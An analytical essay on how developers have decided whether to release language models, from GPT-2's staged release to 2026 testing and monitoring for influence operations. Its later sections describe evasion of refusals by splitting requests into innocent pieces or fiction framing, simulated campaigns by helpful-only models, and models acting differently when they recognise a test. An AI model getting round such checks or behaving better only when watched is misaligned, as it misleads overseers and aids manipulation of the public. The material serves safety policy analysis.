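When developers decide whether to release a model, no one can yet know who will misuse it or how many people the resulting text will reach. The best-documented example is GPT-2. OpenAI released it in stages over nine months of 2019, starting with small versions and looking for misuse before releasing larger ones.

### GPT-2 in four stages

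GPT-2 came in four sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. Larger versions wrote more coherent text.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The full model might help people produce deceptive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | Riskier than the first, but many others could train something similar |
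| August | 774 million | More than five groups had copied GPT-2, and readers found its articles credible |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | No strong evidence of misuse, and little gain in credibility over the August version |

In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again within six months. It introduced the idea of staged release in May, when it also began sharing the unpublished versions with selected partners.

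OpenAI also reported that, before the May release, it had considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much human work that took, and how soon others might publish an equivalent. It had looked for misuse, asked experts about misuse it couldn't observe, and weighed demand for beneficial uses. But it set no thresholds, so an outsider could not tell what finding would have stopped the release.

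By August, four universities and institutes were studying the full model. Cornell tested whether readers believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute examined extremist uses. The University of Oregon looked for bias, while the University of Texas at Austin tested whether detectors still worked after fine-tuning. Under the agreements that Solaiman and colleagues summarise, partners could use the model only for approved research and could not pass it on. They had to report back to OpenAI and show it their papers before submission so that it could protect confidential information. OpenAI published the agreement for other developers to reuse, and said that misuse of the August version or a partner's findings might still change its plans.

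In November 2019 OpenAI reported that people in the Cornell survey had rated the credibility of GPT-2's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The last increase was so small that it made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full model. That is a fair argument about the last step, but comparing each model only with the one before it can make every stage look safe. Of the total rise of 0.84 points, 0.65 came with the 774-million version, which OpenAI had already released in August.

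By November other developers had published larger models, so withholding GPT-2 offered very little protection. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule so that the field would have a complete staged release as a test case.

### The argument for withholding a model

The case for holding a model back rests on three premises:

- The model gives abusers uplift.
- Nobody else will soon publish an equivalent.
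- People use the delay to prepare.

Suppose that somebody else will publish an equivalent in T months. Each month of withholding prevents an amount of harm h, but also costs b in lost research and useful products. If preparation during the delay reduces later harm by r, the net benefit of withholding is

T × (h − b) + r

Nobody had figures for these quantities in 2019, but the formula still helps clarify the debate, because OpenAI's critics disputed different terms. Some thought T was short, others thought h was small, and others thought withholding the model would hinder preparation and so reduce r.

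### How long the delay could last

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He estimated that copying the model would take 80 graphics processors, rented for a month at about $50,000, and that trial and error might double the cost. A group could instead buy eight processors and do it in ten months for about $20,000. He expected at least a couple of months to pass before anyone succeeded.

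A public copy of the full GPT-2 appeared after about six months, when a group at Brown University released a model of the same size in late August. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being hard to replicate. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* put the cost of training at about $50,000. The two students who led the work wanted to show that replicating the model didn't require a rich laboratory.

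Other groups could have published earlier but chose not to. OpenAI had spoken with more than five that had replicated GPT-2, and as of August none had released a full-size model. The software company Hugging Face and the makers of Grover had also adopted staged releases. Another person trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model but decided to keep it private. He explained in *Addendum* that it was weaker than the original but that publishing it would undermine his message. The length of the delay therefore depended on the price of computing and on what other researchers thought was responsible, which OpenAI could influence.

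This kind of restraint is fragile because a single release ends the delay for everyone. If five groups each have an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Falling costs also increase the number of groups that could release a model. About five years after GPT-2's release, Andrej Karpathy needed only one rented machine to reproduce it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. Willison (2024) puts the cost of training a GPT-2-class model at around $20, probably for the smallest version.

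### Whom the delay would have stopped

Howard thought the most likely serious abuser was a foreign government, which could afford $100,000. Small organisations that might have built defences were among those who couldn't. He wanted to avoid releasing a dangerous tool without warning, but he also thought the best protection was for many people to use the same technology to identify and answer disinformation. He ended by saying he didn't know whether OpenAI should publish.

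His argument considerably narrows the first premise. Well-funded groups could train their own model, and OpenAI's forum monitoring suggested that the least skilled could do little with GPT-2. Withholding the model was therefore most useful against people in between, such as a programmer who could build a spam tool around a finished model but couldn't pay to train one. OpenAI had evidence that such people existed, but not that they were about to act.

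The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to how OpenAI reached its decision. It said the company had published a list of general risks without a rigorous assessment, and had given the full model to journalists but not to academics who could have studied those risks. It also rejected OpenAI's comparison with responsible disclosure, the practice of keeping a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. Fake news has no manufacturer to fix it, and in February OpenAI had set no date for publication.

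The Gradient's *OpenAI* (2019), an essay by its editor Hugh Zhang, distinguishes destructive technologies from deceptive ones. People who know about Photoshop are more suspicious of photographs, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout. Zhang concluded that the way to weaken a deceptive technology is to make its power widely known. He accepted that a short delay before release might be wise if the developer committed to a date.

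The need to warn the public is a better argument for publicity than for publishing weights, since a demonstration can also serve as a warning. Later experiments weaken the argument further. They found that labelling messages as machine-written did not make them less persuasive, though labelling may still help against astroturfing.

OpenAI addressed some of these objections. It gave academics access to the full model through the partnerships, and in May it published about 250,000 sample texts for each model size and setting so that anyone could work on detecting synthetic text. It had acknowledged from the start that others might replicate its work.

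Jack Clark, its policy director, defended the exercise on different grounds. He told MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. He was counting preparation for later models as part of r in the formula, so the delay could be worthwhile even if GPT-2 was nearly harmless. But a delay meant as practice can look like a false alarm and make people less likely to believe the next warning. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

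### What the lack of observed misuse could prove

OpenAI could find misuse only in places it could monitor, and its searches were better suited to finding boastful forum users than state agencies. Staged release also left little time to observe misuse, since the 774-million-parameter version had been public for less than three months when OpenAI released the full model.

Say that a group intends to use the August version and is equally likely to start in any month, taking a year on average. The chance that it starts within three months is

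1 − e^(−3/12) ≈ 22%

So even an observer who missed nothing would see no misuse 78% of the time. The one-year average is a guess. A few months without observed misuse could rule out an immediate rush to misuse the model, but not slow adoption.

The evidence also came from a model other than the full version, and misuse could rise sharply from one version to the next. If an operator breaks even when 25% of outputs are usable, a version that reaches 20% may attract no abusers while the next one attracts many. Middlebury's experiments and the Cornell survey partly filled this gap because they tested the full model.

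OpenAI also could not tell why it had seen so little misuse. GPT-2 may not have been worth misusing, or abusers may have been waiting for the full version. If they were waiting, OpenAI found little misuse only because it was withholding the full model, yet that finding helped end the withholding. And if serious misuse had appeared in the autumn, OpenAI could have cancelled the last stage of the release but could not have recalled the 774-million-parameter version.

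A search of forums could miss a real deployment. In 2019, a medical student submitted comments generated by GPT-2 to Idaho's Medicaid consultation as research, and people know about it because he reported it. Someone with a financial interest in the outcome would have had no reason to report it.

The years since are better evidence than those nine months, and nobody has documented a large wave of abuse using GPT-2. Barracuda's email study can't rule one out, though, because it counted every email flagged before ChatGPT's release as a false alarm.

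### Grover and the argument from detection

Zellers and colleagues, who built the news-writing model Grover, found that it was the best detector of its own articles. They concluded that people would have little defence against attackers if developers kept strong generators private.

Rowan Zellers gave further reasons in *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019). A propagandist needs text that stays on message, and getting it from Grover still took a lot of human labour. The largest version cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary could train a bigger one. Researchers therefore needed a strong model to study before that happened.

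Even so, the team released only the smaller versions to the public and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied. Zellers called this vetting far from ideal, because it took a lot of time and his group had made up the rules alone.

The team's detection results support this compromise better than they support full publication. A detector built on the middle-sized Grover was right about 79.5% of the time on articles generated by the largest version, and one built on the largest was right 91.6% of the time. When researchers had few of the adversary's articles to train a detector on, adding articles generated by a smaller Grover raised accuracy from around 50% to about 78%. Publishing the smaller versions thus gave the public a good part of the defensive benefit, and specialists could apply for access to the largest.

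OpenAI's experience also suggests that defenders may not need the generator. Its GPT-2 detector was about 95% accurate and used RoBERTa, a published Facebook model that is normally used to analyse text, not write it. Detectors based on a similar model had done much worse in the Grover tests. The difference may be due to the training data, since Zellers and colleagues allowed each detector only 5,000 Grover articles, while OpenAI had hundreds of thousands of samples. If so, a developer can help defenders a great deal by publishing a model's outputs while withholding its weights.

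A model's outputs are less useful to researchers when abusers fine-tune the model, because detectors then become less accurate and researchers need the weights to make realistic test cases. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it prevented replication. OpenAI's partnership with the University of Texas dealt with this problem for one team, but not for researchers who had no agreement.

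### CTRL and outside review

In September 2019 Salesforce, a business software company, released all its CTRL models at once. The largest had 1.63 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-2. *CTRL* (2019) describes "control codes" that let a user specify what kind of text the model should write, such as a product review with a given number of stars. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave users' weak control over the text as one reason language models might not be worth much to state-backed groups. By that reasoning, the control codes arguably made CTRL more useful to an abuser than GPT-2.

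Salesforce's researchers valued openness and believed that voluntary moratoriums had a poor record with technologies that have many uses. They asked experts at the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society body, to review the release beforehand. They also held a foresight exercise, in which they imagined possible futures without estimating how likely each was. With the model they published a code of conduct, a set of questions for users to consider, and an email address where people could describe how they were using it.

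The outside review addressed one of EFF's complaints, that a single organisation can't judge the effects of its own work objectively. The later steps were weaker. Salesforce acknowledged that the code had no legal force, and a spammer is unlikely to write in. Leaving out probabilities may help people think of unexpected dangers, but it leaves them no way to decide which are serious enough to delay a release.

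### GPT-3 behind a service

OpenAI had released GPT-2 for download in stages, but in June 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an API, at first to a limited group of users. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the service would earn money for research, few organisations could run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could respond to misuse by cutting off access.

Customers needed OpenAI's approval before an application could go live. Reviewers asked who would use it, how risky it was, and how much control users had over what it wrote. OpenAI considered applications especially easy to misuse if they let people generate large amounts of text from any request. It said it would end access for uses including spam, astroturfing, harassment and intentional deception.

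Releasing a model through an API made OpenAI less dependent on forecasts of misuse, because it could begin with a few customers and correct its rules. With GPT-2, it had to judge the danger before publishing each version and could not reverse a mistake. But the API also made money, and a company with no safety concerns might have chosen it too, so the choice is poor evidence of how much weight OpenAI gave to misuse.

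Some of the original assumptions soon proved wrong once the service was in use. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors, whose purposes were much more varied than influence operations and included promoting dubious medical products. OpenAI had expected long misleading articles to be the main political danger and had limited the length of outputs, but a pilot study found that these limits had little effect on violations. It came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk. By then it had ended the waiting list for access.

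Restricting access to weights is harder. In 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, but the weights soon leaked. Nobody could retrieve the copies, and two US senators wrote to Meta to complain about its release strategy.

### Marginal risk and open weights

As capable open models multiplied, the question became how much risk one more would add. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step assessment of this marginal risk. An analyst should identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily defences could adapt, and state the remaining assumptions.

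Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Musser's cost analysis, for instance, clearly identifies the threat and its assumptions, but it doesn't examine how well existing defences work or whether the extra content would influence anyone. They also think distributing disinformation probably costs more than writing it. They found similar gaps in Julian Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing, which barely covers how well email services already block such messages.

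The evidence on bulk spam and disinformation can be arranged under the same six steps:

| Step | Bulk spam | Disinformation from fake accounts and sites |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A seller sends huge numbers of messages for a tiny response | An agency or government invents many apparently independent voices |
| Existing risk | Storm sent hundreds of millions of templated messages in 2008 | Russia's Internet Research Agency paid people to write posts |
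| Existing defences | Filters stopped most of Storm's messages | Platforms remove linked accounts; editors can reject articles |
| Evidence of added risk | Models wrote about half of spam by 2025, but counts of total volume conflict | CopyCop very probably used open models; more text has seldom meant more readers |
| Ease of defence | Filters can use the sender and links, whoever wrote the text | Platforms can look for coordinated behaviour; private conversations are harder to police |
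| Uncertainty | Nobody knows how much of the spam came from open models | Developers can't see open models in use, and few people measure reach |

Another open model seems to add little to the risk of bulk spam, because spam was already cheap to write and existing defences do not depend on who wrote a message. The added risk of disinformation is less certain, because an open model lets an operator avoid the monitoring that has exposed many campaigns, which helps the operator even if they publish no more than before.

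How much a new model helps an operator depends on what the operator could use instead. Musser estimates that the first good open model weakens monitoring much more than later ones do. But small gains can accumulate. If ten successive models each let an operator do 3% more than the last, the operator can do 34% more in total, although no single developer contributed much.

Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. Such a study fails to show that open models increase the risk, but it does not rule that out. This matters because a developer can publish withheld weights later but can't take back published ones. Withholding weights also has disadvantages for as long as it lasts, and the framework does not weigh those against the risk. Kapoor and colleagues say that it is not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model.

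### What decides a release now

By 2024 OpenAI was describing both open weights and supervised services as legitimate ways to release a model. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) recalled that the lack of significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish GPT-2 in full. This is simpler than its 2019 account, which also cited replication and the small gain in credibility.

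The comment sets a different standard for new models. OpenAI wanted developers of the most expensive ones to test for catastrophic risks before any kind of release. Its own risk categories were cyberattacks, autonomous operation, individualised persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Bulk text was not a separate category, and individualised persuasion is a different danger from spam. OpenAI said that tests of open-weight models should include versions deliberately fine-tuned to be more harmful, since users can remove safeguards.

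OpenAI applied this approach in August 2025 to gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had postponed the release in July for more safety tests, noting that the company could not take the weights back. According to the model card, which describes the tests, OpenAI staff fine-tuned the larger model to simulate an attacker seeking help with biology or cyberattacks. They judged that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high capability. They also found that some existing open models did about as well as this version on most of the biology tests.

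This assessment covered the marginal risk from weapons and hacking. Mass-produced text was not among the dangers that decided the release. A reasonable argument for leaving it out is that propagandists could already use Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek or Qwen, so another free model would save them little, although small savings can add up.

GPT-2 still appears to be the clearest case of a developer holding back a language model mainly because it could write deceptive text in bulk, and there seems to be no recent equivalent. Willison (2024) reports that Clark, who later moved to Anthropic, has looked back on the decision and still supports one 2019 recommendation, that governments monitor the spread and social effects of AI more systematically. But Clark is wary of giving governments new powers, because he thinks they would never give them back.

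## How models are tested now, and the case for monitoring instead

Deceptive text was OpenAI's main reason for caution about GPT-2, but it is now a minor subject in safety documents that deal mostly with weapons, hacking and loss of human control. Developers also disagree about how to handle it. Before releasing a new model, Anthropic tests whether it could run an influence operation, whereas OpenAI prefers to catch the people behind such operations once they are using a model.

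### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company measures and what safeguards a model with those abilities needs. The first version, from 2023, tracked persuasion, which OpenAI removed from the framework in April 2025.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says a danger should be tracked if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself met these five criteria. A separate list covers dangers that don't yet meet them but deserve research, such as models that copy themselves or deliberately underperform in tests. Persuasion is on neither list. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political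 campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI did not explain which criteria persuasion failed. Plausibility can't have been the problem, because the company had already been closing influence operations' accounts for a year. Measurement is harder, since experiments can show how far a model changes opinions, but few people measure how many readers an operation reaches. It is also doubtful that the harm is severe enough. A later OpenAI document gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident as examples of severe harm, and nobody has traced harm on that scale to machine-written propaganda.

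Bulk propaganda isn't new either, because governments already paid people to write it. Most campaigns take weeks or months, which gives platforms time to delete the accounts, but some harm can't be undone. Correcting a false polling date doesn't help after the polls close, and a dissident whose identity an operator has exposed can't become anonymous again. Private conversations with thousands of people at once are more plausibly new than another batch of posts, because they used to cost too much for most operators.

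If a danger must be measurable to be listed, it may stay off the list because nobody has a good test for it, and the company then has less reason to build one. The research list could have solved this problem, so it is odd that OpenAI left persuasion off that list too.

### The return as "harmful manipulation"

Regulation brought the subject back in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under several laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act. Its four risk categories are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic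 processes.

The new category is broader than the old one, persuasion, because most of its definition describes what people might do with a model rather than what the model can do. It covers an agency that fakes a crowd with 300 posts, even if none of them would persuade anybody. But all of OpenAI's examples are political, and the definition doesn't mention spam or fraud, even though an investment scam also distorts behaviour on purpose.

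Developers now have a category for harmful manipulation because of European rules. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess in their most capable models. Signatories must both evaluate these models and monitor them after release.

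The Californian law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and assesses harmful manipulation under it. Like OpenAI, the company treats manipulation separately from the dangers in its main safety policy. That policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, and each threshold determines what safeguards a model needs.

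Google DeepMind added the risk to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model meets the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm. A network of fake accounts that hardly anybody reads would fall well short of that.

OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for manipulation, so no test result could show that a model had crossed one. The company describes three tiers of capability, with examples, for each of its other three categories, but has only a paragraph on manipulation, in which it calls its approach "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other categories but is still working out how to do so for manipulation.

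### The argument for monitoring

OpenAI believes that system-wide measures such as monitoring after release are the best way to address many of these risks, and that testing the model beforehand is less suitable. The framework states this conclusion with little argument. It seems to need four premises:

- Whether a text is manipulative depends on who posts it, how and why, as well as on the words.
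- A test before release can't reproduce those circumstances.
- The developer can observe them once people are using the model.
- The developer can then stop an operation before it does serious harm.

The best-supported claim is that a message's wording isn't enough to identify misuse. A worried parent and a paid agency can post the same complaint about the water. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026), a paper about simulating influence campaigns, likewise argues that nobody can identify a coordinated campaign from isolated messages. Monitoring has also revealed facts that no test of a model could, such as the job titles of Iranian propagandists. In October 2026, monitoring let OpenAI expose a Russian and an Iranian operation from what their staff typed into ChatGPT.

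Whether monitoring stops operations early enough depends on how quickly it works. Suppose that an operation does harm h each month and that the developer has a chance d of catching it in any given month. The expected harm before the developer catches it is

h / d

If an operation has a one-in-four chance of being banned each month, it lasts four months on average. If the chance is one in twenty, it lasts twenty months. That may be acceptable for a website without readers, but not for a campaign that needs only the last week before an election. The formula assumes that a ban ends the operation, but operators often come back with new accounts.

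### Open weights and untested models

Monitoring fails completely if the operator runs an open-weight model, because the developer's d is then zero. This objection is awkward for OpenAI, which tested its open-weight gpt-oss models for help with biology and hacking before publishing them. If OpenAI prefers to monitor for manipulation rather than run similar tests for it, it has no equivalent protection for a model it can't monitor.

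The objection matters most for the first open model that can do something new, such as run a convincing campaign with almost no supervision, because the developer could learn of the danger in time only by testing the model before release. It matters less if operators can already download an equally good model.

Monitoring also can't show what people will do with a model that nobody has used yet. Anthropic found that the misuse it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of illicit distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its outputs), none involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable class. The influence operations in the report are therefore poor evidence of what an operator could do with Mythos. But their operators filled dozens of websites and ran networks of fake accounts with weaker models, which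 suggests that model capability was not what limited them.

A developer can use each method to improve the other. Anthropic based its test requests about elections on patterns in real use, which it could see only because it monitors its service. Investigators can in turn learn from tests which new kinds of abuse to look for. The case for monitoring is a good reason to use it alongside tests rather than in place of them.

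### Testing whether a model refuses

Refusal tests measure whether a model would help someone who asks it to do harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes several. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for the general public, and Mythos has looser restrictions on biology and hacking for users Anthropic has vetted.

The simplest test uses single requests. Anthropic sent the model 300 election-related requests that broke its rules and 300 that were harmless. Without the safety instructions that Anthropic's consumer website adds, the model handled 99.67% of the forbidden requests safely, which corresponds to one failure in 300. It refused none of the harmless ones. Both results matter because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the forbidden requests but be useless to a journalist.

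Anthropic's broader test of single requests covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. It doesn't include Bengali, the language of the invented news from Gaibandha. A high average across the tested languages doesn't guarantee that a model refuses equally well in others.

Long conversations are a harder test. Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user, gradually steering the conversation towards something harmful. Mythos 5.1 behaved appropriately from start to finish in 90% of the conversations about elections, plus or minus 5 percentage points.

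An operator can try more than once. If one conversation in ten goes wrong and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one lapse in k attempts is

1 − 0.9ᵏ

which passes 50% at the seventh attempt. A lapse need not give the operator anything valuable, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. But someone with 29 accounts, like the operator in Gaibandha, can afford many failures.

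For the September card, Anthropic also wrote a new set of test conversations about influence operations, ten for each of 16 scenarios, in which partial help counts as a failure. In some, the user wants a network of invented citizens, state propaganda adapted for a new audience, or profiles of dissidents. The requests often look like ordinary office work, such as debugging code, sorting posts or editing copy, and the user reveals the deception gradually.

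Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately from start to finish in about 65% of these conversations, compared with 79% for the earlier Fable 5. The difference is about 22 of the 160 conversations, so two or three difficult scenarios could account for all of it. The 65% score also isn't evidence that Fable 5.1 is worse at refusing influence operations than election abuse, because Anthropic grades each subject by different rules.

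The new test is much closer to real misuse than a list of blunt requests. Operators have used models to code, translate, edit and write reports for their bosses, and many of those tasks are harmless in themselves. In one test conversation, the model refused to produce the coordinated posting schedule and fake account histories that would have made a social media campaign's accounts look independent, but it helped with legitimate messages that a real operator could still have used.

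Fiction raises a similar problem. When a simulated user asked for a scene in a novel involving a deceptive phone call about polling places, the model wrote the scene but left out the caller's script, explaining that it would work just as well outside the novel. In another case, the model repeatedly refused to make a list of supporters with invented identities, but in refusing it gave some help anyway by describing how somebody could put one together.

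The test closest to ordinary spam gives the model control of a computer and 112 harmful tasks, divided among surveillance, harmful content and "scaled abuse". Mythos 5.1 refused 96 of them (85.71%), while the less powerful Opus 5 refused 93.75%. The overall rate doesn't show how many of the 16 tasks Mythos 5.1 didn't refuse involved bulk messages.

The live service could be safer than these results suggest. Anthropic ran the tests without the service's real-time checks and later investigations, which might catch an operator the model had helped.

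Test results could also be too optimistic if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. The evidence for this comes from a different set of tests, Anthropic's audit of whether a model's behaviour matches its intended values. cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Mythos 5.2, released in November, appeared to treat the situation as a test and act on that belief in 43% of the audit's transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. If awareness makes a model more cautious, it will refuse more often in tests than in ordinary use.

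### A campaign on a simulated network

Refusal tests don't measure what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals, so Anthropic tests a helpful-only model, a version with little of the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic has this version run a whole campaign on simulated social media.

Anthropic introduced the test with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* explains that the simulated platforms had moderation and other obstacles, so the model had to do more than write posts. The two scenarios were an astroturfing campaign to suppress votes and a campaign to inflame divisions within a country. The helpful-only model met 59.5% of the success criteria in one scenario and 42.1% in the other. The fully trained model scored close to zero.

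Anthropic changed the method for Claude Opus 5 in July, so those percentages aren't directly comparable with later scores. In the current version, the model runs a campaign over several simulated weeks, during which it can create or acquire accounts, publish posts and track how they perform. The platforms ban accounts and limit how often they can post, which tests whether the model can adapt. The test has three levels of difficulty, and the higher levels have more personas, more platforms or longer campaigns.

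The model runs each scenario eight times at each level. Anthropic reports the median score out of 32 at the hardest level.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

A median shows what a typical run achieves, but up to three of the eight runs could have gone badly without changing it much. That matters if the operator wants to leave the model unsupervised, because one reckless run could expose a network that took months to build. An operator who can tolerate losing some networks would care more about the best run, which the median also doesn't show.

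The fully trained models refused the task, as Anthropic expected, because both scenarios plainly break its rules. This is reassuring if an operator reveals the whole plan at once, but few operators would need to. They can ask for the posts in one conversation and the code in another, without mentioning voters in either.

Tests of hacking have shown something similar. In ten sessions, outside testers asked Fable 5.1 for innocent-looking pieces of work without showing it the target or the overall aim. In four, they eventually got a working attack, but only after a weaker model had supplied the crucial parts. An influence campaign is easier to divide up because each post is ready to publish as soon as the model has written it, whereas a fragment of an attack program still has to work with the rest.

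### Tier 2 and the inconclusive result

Anthropic's compliance framework has two tiers for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors.

Tier 2 requires that the model be able to run deceptive influence operations from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also show that it can build relationships and exploit trust by itself, and manipulate people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

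In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 placed the helpful-only version "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation". In September, helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive for two reasons. The model had scored at or near the simulation's maximum score, so the test no longer distinguished well between models near the threshold. Claude also simulated the targets, so their reactions couldn't show whether real people would come to trust the model or keep a changed belief afterwards.

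Both reasons are sound, but they make a low score more informative than a high one. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a model with Tier 2 abilities would get a high score 90% of the time, and a model without them would do so 60% of the time because simulated people are easy to influence. If the model is equally likely to be either kind before the test, a high score raises the probability of Tier 2 only from 50% to 60%, while a low score reduces it to 20%. OpenAI describes the same limitation in some of its own tests, which can help rule out a dangerous capability but can't establish that a model has it.

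OpenAI reports that when tests fail to rule out a danger, it has sometimes treated the model as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence. Anthropic has done the same with biological and chemical weapons. In July, it could not say with full confidence whether Opus 5 would significantly help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but it applied the safeguards for a model that could.

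By that standard, the cautious response would be to treat Mythos 5.1 as a Tier 2 model until a better test shows otherwise. Anthropic says it is strengthening its safeguards while it develops such a test, so the practical difference may be small. One plausible reason to treat the cases differently is that a mistake about a biological weapon could kill many people, while a mistake about an influence operation may only lead to a website with no readers. But Anthropic's stated reasons concern only the quality of the evidence, not the severity of the harm.

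It is also unclear how much better a model has to be to move from "well below" the threshold to within its range. Mythos 5.1 scored only 2.5 points more than Opus 5 in the polarisation scenario. The gap in the voter suppression scenario was 6 points, which may be why the two models were classified differently. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related complaint about Anthropic's biological tests in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He says each model scores higher than the last, and asks what score would have triggered the next threshold.

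The Tier 2 condition of "less than 10% human oversight" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to hours of work, decisions or messages. The person in Gaibandha set up a system that used a model below the Mythos class and ran with very little supervision. It might have met the condition if oversight is measured in hours, but it would not have reached Tier 2 because it didn't build relationships with anyone.

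### How to test against people

No company could ethically test a model by running a secret campaign to suppress real votes, but researchers can study willing participants. The experiment by Velez and colleagues came closest to testing Tier 2's condition about changing beliefs unnoticed. Their chatbot had little effect over eight weeks, though they had told it to be restrained. Before releasing a new model, developers could run similar studies using conversations designed to build trust, and explain the purpose to participants afterwards.

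Schroeder took another approach and built a larger simulation, of a platform with up to 100,000 agents. It records who the actors are, what they are allowed to do, which members of the simulated population see each message and how their beliefs change. An investigator can therefore trace a campaign from the plan to the audience, which is rarely possible on a real network. But the researcher chooses the belief variables and the rules for measuring them, so the simulation can show that a campaign would work if people reacted in a certain way, but not that real people react that way.

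A test that measures only beliefs would also miss the success of operations meant mainly to change what people talk about, like the Russian ones that Jackson and Hendrix discuss. OpenAI's definition could cover such operations because it concerns behaviour and public opinion, but Tier 2 includes a condition about beliefs that they could succeed without meeting.

### What each method measures

Each method bears on only some of the questions that decide how serious the threat is.

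| Method | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests | Refusal when the harm is obvious | Disguised or divided requests |
| Long conversations | Refusal when the harm emerges gradually | How useful any help would be |
| Anthropic's simulated campaign | Capability without refusals | Real audiences |
| Schroeder's simulation | Exposure and belief change under chosen rules | Whether real people would react that way |
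| Persuasion experiments | Effects on people who are paying attention | Getting their attention |
| Monitoring | Actors, their output and sometimes their motives | Open models and most of the audience |

Tests of models can't measure motive. In a test, a helpful-only model runs a voter suppression campaign because an experimenter tells it to, so its score doesn't show whether anybody wants such a campaign or would choose an AI system to run it. Only evidence about actual people can show that, which is a strong argument for monitoring even where tests work well.

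Developers neglect reach almost as much. Anthropic's simulation includes moderation and tracks how posts perform, so it measures whether a model can keep a campaign running against resistance. But real platforms have many users who ignore new accounts, and a simulation would have to reproduce this to predict reach. The French agency LKM would have done well in a test of text production, yet it found almost no readers.

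Cost is the easiest gap to fill. Both of Anthropic's tiers concern how much work a model can automate, but the share of steps it automates can differ from the share of the cost it saves. Testers could record how many hours a person needs to complete the simulated campaign with and without the model, and add the price of running the model. This would give them an estimate of uplift as well as a score.

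The simulation also needs an outside baseline. Anthropic compares Mythos 5.1 with its own earlier models, which shows that the newest one is better at running campaigns but not what it adds to the tools an operator already has. Running the best open models through the same simulation would provide that baseline. If one of them scored 28 out of 32, an operator who met a refusal from Claude could switch to it and lose little. If the best scored only 15, Anthropic's refusals and monitoring would keep operators from a valuable capability until some developer published the weights of a much stronger model.
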